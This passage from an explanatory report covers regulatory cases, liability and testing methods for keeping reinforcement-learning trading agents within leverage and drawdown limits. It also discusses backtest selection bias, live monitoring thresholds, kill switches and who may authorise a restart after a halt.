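The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 (*Final Notice*, 2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33,880,000 for failures that included breaking the Authority's rule on controls for algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was the Authority's first enforcement action under those rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Authority. Citigroup didn't dispute the findings and received a 30% discount on each fine for settling (Foot Anstey, *Enforcement Watch*). Without the discount, the fines would have totalled about £88 million.

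Neither case involved reinforcement learning. Knight's losses came from old human-written code, and Citigroup's from a typing error and a conventional execution algorithm. The regulators penalised weak controls, not the breach of a client's mandate. But both cases show how a regulator is likely to treat a firm whose limits are written down or displayed on a screen but can't stop an order.

### Tyndaris and the K1 system

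Tyndaris v MMWWVWM, a dispute in London's Commercial Court, is closer to a case about a learning agent. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Tyndaris, an investment manager, had used an AI system called K1 to run an account for the company of a Hong Kong investor, Samathur Li Kin-kan. K1 read news and social media to predict the prices of US share futures. The account lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018.

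Li's side blamed a stop-loss order and argued that the order wouldn't have been triggered if K1 had been as sophisticated as Tyndaris claimed. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's company counterclaimed for about $23 million. Tyndaris denied exaggerating what K1 could do and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

The parties apparently settled before trial, so no judge decided whether K1's trading or Tyndaris's testing had been good enough. The dispute was private, so it led to no regulatory fine. The counterclaim mainly concerned what Tyndaris had told its client, not a breach of a leverage or drawdown limit, and it isn't clear that K1 used reinforcement learning. So none of the three cases produced a ruling on a learned policy that broke its mandate.

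### Who answers for the breach

A client will normally turn to the manager first, because the manager signed the mandate. Under the CSSF's circular, a party that causes a loss by failing in its duties must pay for the loss, and a manager remains responsible for tasks it delegates. A manager who buys a trading policy from a supplier is in much the same position with its client as one who trained the policy itself.

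What the client has to prove depends on the contract. If the manager promised that leverage "will not exceed 2.0 at the time of any purchase", the purchase that took it to 2.4 broke the promise, however careful the manager was. But many management agreements make the manager liable only for negligence, fraud or deliberate default. The client then has to show that a careful manager would have prevented the purchase, perhaps by pointing out that a simple filter would have blocked it.

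A broker is responsible to its regulator for its own pre-trade controls, as Knight was, but it is usually not liable to the client for a breach of the mandate. If the broker promised the manager that its software would apply the mandate's limits and the software failed, the manager could try to recover the loss from the broker.

The manager may also have a claim against the model's supplier if the model didn't perform as the supplier promised. Supply contracts often cap such claims at the fees paid, which could be far less than a trading loss. A supplier can also argue that the manager changed the reward, switched off the filter or used the model in a market it wasn't trained for.

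Executives can also be personally responsible. The SEC found that the chief executive's 2012 certification of Knight's controls was defective, although its order was against the firm alone. In the UK, regulators can penalise senior managers for a breach in their area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who approved a learned policy without asking what would stop it from exceeding its limits would find that decision hard to defend.

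A model's decision may explain how a breach happened, but the model can't sign a contract or pay compensation, and people chose its policy, data, limits and the account it could trade. A Singapore court considered a related argument in B2C2 v Quoine (2019), which concerned a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange had reversed the trades and claimed they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, because the program had no knowledge or intentions of its own.

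That judgment concerned a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and the judge left open how the law should treat more autonomous systems. A trained policy is also deterministic if its weights are fixed and it always takes its average action. But its developer didn't write the rule it follows, and may have no idea what it will do in a market it wasn't trained on. A court can therefore learn much less about a particular trade from what the developer knew.

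### Does unpredictability change the standard of care?

The first argument for leniency is that negligence usually requires foreseeable harm. A manager may have trained a policy carefully, tested it on years of data and still had no reason to expect a strange purchase in a rare market state. If the manager must pay for every such surprise, it may go back to human traders, who might breach more often. It would also have to charge clients for the risk, and some clients would prefer lower fees.

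Opponents reply that a manager can know that a learned policy can make unexpected trades without being able to predict each one. Employers can't predict each mistake by a human trader either, but they are generally liable for negligent ones. The manager also chose the policy and earns fees from it, while the client can't inspect it. Some would make the manager liable for any active breach, even without negligence. The CSSF's classification gives this view some support, because it counts breaches caused by inadvertent errors or IT failures as active.

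A third view keeps the ordinary standard of reasonable care but expects more precautions when a trader is harder to predict. This view seems the most convincing for leverage and concentration limits, because a filter can prevent active breaches of both, and the simulation by Borjigin and He suggests that it needn't cost much. When prevention costs little, the policy's unpredictability is a poor excuse for omitting the filter, because it is a reason to install one.

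Drawdown limits leave more room for disagreement, because a large enough jump in prices can cause a breach despite any filter. A court would have to decide whether the agent's exposure before the fall was reasonable for its cushion. A manager who had allowed for a 10% overnight drop and faced one of 12% would have a fair defence, but one whose agent held ten times its cushion because the past month had been calm would not. In cases between these, expert witnesses could disagree about how large a fall a careful manager should have expected.

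## How can compliance be tested and monitored?

A firm can test compliance by running a trained policy through many market histories and recording every breach. But five years without a breach are still consistent with a 45% chance of at least one in the next year, so the firm also has to monitor the live account and cut positions before the account reaches a hard limit.

### What to measure

An agent's average return doesn't show whether it kept to its mandate. A compliance test needs at least these measurements:

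| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of days in breach | Days with a breach divided by all days, separately for active and passive breaches |
| Depth | Distance beyond the limit, such as 0.4 for leverage of 2.4 under a cap of 2.0 |
| Duration | Time from the start of a breach until the account is back within the limit |
| Time to correction | Time from detection until the agent's or the firm's own trades end the breach |
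| Worst path | Deepest drawdown and highest leverage on any simulated path |
| Variation across seeds | All of the above for each training seed |
| Filter interventions | Share of orders that the action filter changes, and the size of the changes |

The share of days in breach is hard to interpret without knowing how far the agent exceeded the limit. Two agents with a leverage cap of 2.0 may each be in breach on five trading days a year, but one reaches 2.02 on five separate days while the other stays at 3.0 for five consecutive days. Short durations can also mislead, because in a rising market, price recoveries can end breaches quickly even if the agent never corrects them.

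The tester should report results for each training seed separately. If four of five policies never breach a limit and the fifth does on 10% of days, the 2% average matches none of them, and a firm that retrains with a new seed could get another policy like the fifth.

Tracking how often the filter changes orders is useful in live trading too. If the filter changed 2% of orders in testing and now changes 15%, the agent is probably facing conditions it hasn't learned to handle, even if it hasn't lost money yet. Halperin and colleagues recommend logging each state, action and outcome, which makes such comparisons possible.

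### Five years without a breach

Suppose an agent completes a test of 1,250 trading days, about five years, without a breach. If it has the same probability p of a breach each day and the days are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^1250. This chance is 5% when p is 0.24%, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a daily rate of up to 0.24%. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach in a year of 252 days is

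1 − (1 − 0.0024)^252 ≈ 45%

To get this figure below 5%, the agent would need about 58 years without a breach.

Breaches aren't independent, though, because they tend to cluster in crises. If each breach lasts ten days, 1,250 days amount to only 125 separate observations, and the agent could be in breach on up to 2.4% of days. The chance of a breach within a year is still 45%, but the breach would last ten days instead of one.

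If an agent breaches only in crises, the number of crises in the test matters more than the number of days. After one crisis without a breach, the agent's chance of breaching in the next could be as high as 95%, at the same level of confidence. After three, it could be as high as 63%. A test from a calm period, however long, provides no evidence about crises. For example, the equal-weight portfolio in the study by Yıldız and colleagues would have shown no breaches in any test without crisis days.

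### One backtest, one maximum drawdown

A price history produces only one maximum drawdown, and slightly different prices could have made it much larger. *Drawdown* (2014) therefore studies the distribution of maximum drawdowns that a portfolio could have had.

Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated the distribution of maximum drawdowns for strategies with a known Sharpe ratio. With a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the median maximum drawdown over three years was 1.16 times annual volatility, and one path in ten exceeded 1.89 times. At a volatility of 10%, these drawdowns equal 11.6% and 18.9% of starting capital. A developer who sees a drawdown of 12% in a backtest can't tell whether the agent usually loses that much or was lucky. The median also rose with the length of the test, from 7.7% over one year to 13.7% over five at the same volatility.

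The danger is greatest for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose heavily. At the same Sharpe ratio and volatility, their median three-year drawdown was lower, at 10.5%, but one path in ten had a drawdown above 24.8%. A typical backtest would therefore make the agent with the worst rare losses look safer.

### Four ways to test a policy

| Method | Drawdown | Leverage | Market impact |
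|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | One maximum per period | Breaches in conditions that occurred | None |
| Block bootstrap | A distribution of maximums | How often price moves push leverage over the cap | None |
| Stress scenario | The loss in a chosen crisis | The excess after a chosen fall | Only what the tester specifies |
| Multi-agent simulation | Losses that forced selling adds | Repeated rounds of falling prices and forced sales | Yes, if the simulated traders respond realistically |

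Historical replay, the ordinary backtest, works well for testing leverage and drawdown when the agent's orders are too small to move the market. But historical data can't respond to the agent's trades, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes, so replay overstates the prices an agent would get if it had to sell a large position in a crash. Training on replay has the same weakness. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the recorded traders never change or withdraw their quotes in response to the learning agents.

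Results can also depend on the backtesting program. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs. Measured drawdown could differ too. For example, a program that values the account only at the close misses any breach that has ended by then.

A block bootstrap builds new histories from pieces of an old one. The tester might cut ten years of daily returns into blocks of 20 days, draw blocks at random with replacement, and join them into a five-year path. *(Non-Parametric) Bootstrap Robust Optimization for Portfolios and Trading Strategies* (Oliveira, Guzman and Firoozye, 2025) uses block resampling because it preserves the dependence between neighbouring days within each block. The tester should draw the same dates for all assets and rerun the policy on every path, since an agent that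 cuts its exposure after losses would trade differently on each.

*Improving the Robustness of Trading Strategy Backtesting with Boltzmann Machines* (2020) includes a bootstrap of a portfolio that balances risk across its assets. The portfolio's actual maximum drawdown in 2018 and 2019 was 3.69%, but 38.5% of the resampled histories had a larger one. However, resampling can't produce a bigger daily fall than the original data contain, and resampling in short blocks breaks up declines that lasted for months.

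A stress scenario puts the policy through a crisis that the tester designs or takes from history. It can combine events that the data don't contain, such as a 23% fall, a broken price feed and a broker that doubles its margin requirement. The tester can also work backwards to find the smallest fall that breaks each limit, though not how likely that fall is. An account at its peak with f = 1.5 reaches a 20% drawdown limit if prices fall by 13.3%. It reaches a leverage cap of 2.0 only if they fall by 33%.

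For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade their own money. Some firms tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on past periods of stress, and some on both. The FCA praised firms that quickly added new episodes of market stress to their tests, but it found that some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or seemed to cover too few scenarios.

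A multi-agent simulation replaces recorded orders with simulated traders that respond to the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, the agent's large orders use up the best available prices, and other traders react when buy and sell orders become unbalanced. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains its agent among simulated traders, because backtests don't capture these reactions. A tester can use such a market to see whether one forced sale leads to another. The result depends on how the developer programmed the other traders, which may keep buying in a crash when real traders would leave the market.

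### Simulated and live results

Simulators can get market impact badly wrong. In real markets, the impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size:

impact = Y·σ·√(Q/V)

where σ is daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the day's volume and Y about 0.5. With σ = 2%, selling a tenth of the day's volume pushes the price down by about 0.3%. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five neural networks that generate artificial streams of orders for US shares. They inserted 100 small orders in the same direction and measured how the price responded.

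For shares in the chipmaker AMD, Y was 4 to 17 times its real value. Real prices reverse a third to a half of the move after the orders stop, but the generated prices showed no credible recovery. Replaying recorded data produced no impact. A replay would therefore understate the cost of a forced sale, while these generated markets would greatly overstate it.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared backtests with paper trading (live prices but simulated money) and real trading on a crypto exchange. For 14 methods over the same months of 2026, maximum drawdown in paper trading differed from the backtest by 3 percentage points on average. The only reinforcement-learning agent among them, MacroHFT, had a maximum drawdown of 16.7% in both the backtest and paper trading. But its drawdown was 45.2% in a backtest on 2025 prices, so the period mattered far more for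 this agent than whether the test was a backtest or paper trading. Yu and colleagues trained it with a single seed.

Four other methods also traded real money for four weeks. One of them, a forecasting model called TRA, had a maximum drawdown of 18.4% in the backtest, 19.1% in paper trading and 21.5% with real money. It would have stayed within a 20% limit in both tests but breached it in live trading. Across the four methods, paper trading predicted live drawdown with an average error of 1.4 percentage points, hardly better than the backtest's 1.5. The difference between intended and actual prices was nearly six times as large in live trading as in paper trading. The sample is small, and none of the methods was a reinforcement-learning trader.

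*OOM-RL* (2026) reports that its language-model trading system did well in simulation but suffered a significant drawdown when it began trading daily with real money. The paper attributes the drawdown to trading frictions, but the study had no second live account for comparison.

### The best of many backtests

Developers usually try many rewards, inputs and seeds, then keep the version with the best backtest. That version probably did well partly by luck. If ten agents each have a volatility of 10% and a true Sharpe ratio of 1, then by Landolfi's figures each has an even chance of a drawdown above 11.6% over three years. If their results are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one stays below 11.6%, so the developer can nearly always present an agent that passed. That agent still has an even chance of exceeding 11.6% in the next three years. Choosing the most profitable agent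 has a similar effect, because paths with unusually high profits tend to have unusually small drawdowns.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for selection when judging profit. It starts from the best daily Sharpe ratio that N strategies without any skill would be expected to reach over T days:

SR₀ = [(1 − c)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))] / √(T − 1)

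Here Φ is the normal distribution function, c is 0.577 and e is 2.718. The deflated ratio is the probability

Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4) )

where SR is the chosen strategy's daily Sharpe ratio, s the skewness of its returns and k their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. With 100 trials and 1,250 days, SR₀ corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.14. If the best agent has a yearly ratio of 1.5 and normal returns, the probability is 79%. It would be over 99.9% if the developer had tried only that agent.

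In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), 545 trials and only 139 test days raised the hurdle to a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above what any of the paper's strategies achieved. Developers can easily undercount their trials, so the system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) records each one automatically. The calculation also needs checking. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 97.8% after about 50 trials, but its own figures for the hurdle, returns and test length give about 88%.

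Similar agents count as fewer trials than the same number of unrelated ones. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) estimates the effective number of trials from the correlations between agents' results, so 100 agents in ten unrelated families of near-identical agents count as about ten trials. The paper also recommends running the entire search on unpredictable artificial prices. If the chosen strategy still does well in a later test period, the procedure is faulty, perhaps because information from the future has leaked into training.

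To correct drawdown for selection bias, the tester can repeat the whole search on resampled histories and compare each selected agent's drawdown during the search with its drawdown in a later period. The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't make this correction. The final agent then needs a test on data that nobody used to choose it. If the developer changes the agent after seeing the result, those data can no longer serve as a fresh test.

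### Monitoring a live account

The monitor should run separately from the agent, so that one error can't mislead both. At each check, perhaps once a minute, it has to:

1. Get positions from the broker or custodian, and prices from a source that the agent doesn't use.
2. Add unfilled orders, assuming that those which increase risk will fill.
3. Calculate equity, leverage and concentration, and adjust the running peak for deposits and withdrawals.
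4. Compare each measure with its warning levels and hard limit.
5. Alert staff, lower the agent's exposure cap or stop the agent, depending on the level.

If a price is missing, the monitor should block orders that add risk instead of relying on the last known value.

When a deposit or withdrawal changes equity, the monitor multiplies the peak by the same factor. Suppose the peak is 120 and equity is 108, a drawdown of 10%. If the client withdraws 27, equity falls to 81 and the new peak is 120 × 81/108 = 90, so drawdown is still 10%. Subtracting 27 from the peak instead would raise the measured drawdown to 12.9%. Similarly, adding a deposit to the peak would make the measured drawdown too low.

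Warning levels give the firm time to reduce exposure before a breach. For a drawdown limit of 20% and a largest expected fall of 10% between trades, the stages could be:

| Drawdown | Largest f | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 1.1 | The agent trades normally |
| 10% to 15% | 0.58 | The monitor alerts the trader and risk staff |
| 15% to 18% | 0.24 | A person must approve any order that adds risk |
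| 18% or more | 0 | The kill switch stops the agent, and staff close its positions |

With these caps, a 10% fall in prices from anywhere within a stage leaves the account above its floor. An account whose drawdown hovers around 10% could trade back and forth as the cap changes, so the higher cap should return only after a clear recovery, for example to a drawdown of 8%.

The kill switch may also cancel stop-loss orders that protect open positions, so the firm has to decide in advance who will manage those positions once the agent stops.

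### When selling at once makes the loss worse

Immediate liquidation can cause the breach it was meant to prevent. Suppose that after a sudden fall in prices, an account has equity of 83, a floor of 80 and 40 in shares of a small company. With few buyers, selling all the shares now would bring 8% less than the last price. The account would lose 3.2 and end at 79.8, below its floor.

If staff instead sell evenly over two days at an average discount of 2%, the expected loss is 0.8. With a daily volatility of 4%, price moves during the sale add a gain or loss with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the chance of ending below 80 is about 5%. But slow selling is a poor choice if the position could lose more than the whole account, as with a short call option, or if the broker is about to sell it anyway.

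Staff can often reduce the risk first by selling index futures against the shares. This cuts market exposure within seconds but raises gross leverage, so a filter that checks only gross leverage might block the trade. If the portfolio already has such a hedge, staff shouldn't close the futures first just because they are easier to trade, since that would leave the shares unhedged until staff could sell them.

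A mandate that requires all positions to be closed immediately doesn't allow for these decisions. It could instead require the agent to stop adding risk immediately and staff to close its positions within a fixed time.

### Who may restart trading

The trader and developer responsible for an agent shouldn't decide alone whether it may trade again after a halt, because they may be eager to win back the loss. The risk department is better suited to decide, with the client's consent if the account broke a hard drawdown limit. The agent should not be able to restart itself. Firms need to assign this authority before a halt. The FCA found that some firms had poorly defined who owned their trading controls or hadn't listed who could operate each algorithm.

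Before a restart, staff have to check positions against the broker's records and find out what went wrong. A trading loss is harder to diagnose than a faulty price feed, because good strategies also have bad runs. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017) calculates how deep or long a drawdown must be to cast doubt on a strategy's assumed Sharpe ratio. At the 5% level, the thresholds are a depth of 1.5/SR times annual volatility and a length of 2.14/SR² years, where SR is the annual Sharpe ratio. For an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, these are 15% and about two years. A 12% drawdown is therefore little reason to think such an agent has stopped working, though under a 20% limit it is a good reason to hold smaller positions.

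After an agent stops at a drawdown of 18%, the client may have to accept a lower floor before the agent can trade in any useful size. The FCA saw firms begin with small, closely watched pilot trades when they released an algorithm. Staff can do the same after a halt, then raise the exposure cap in stages.
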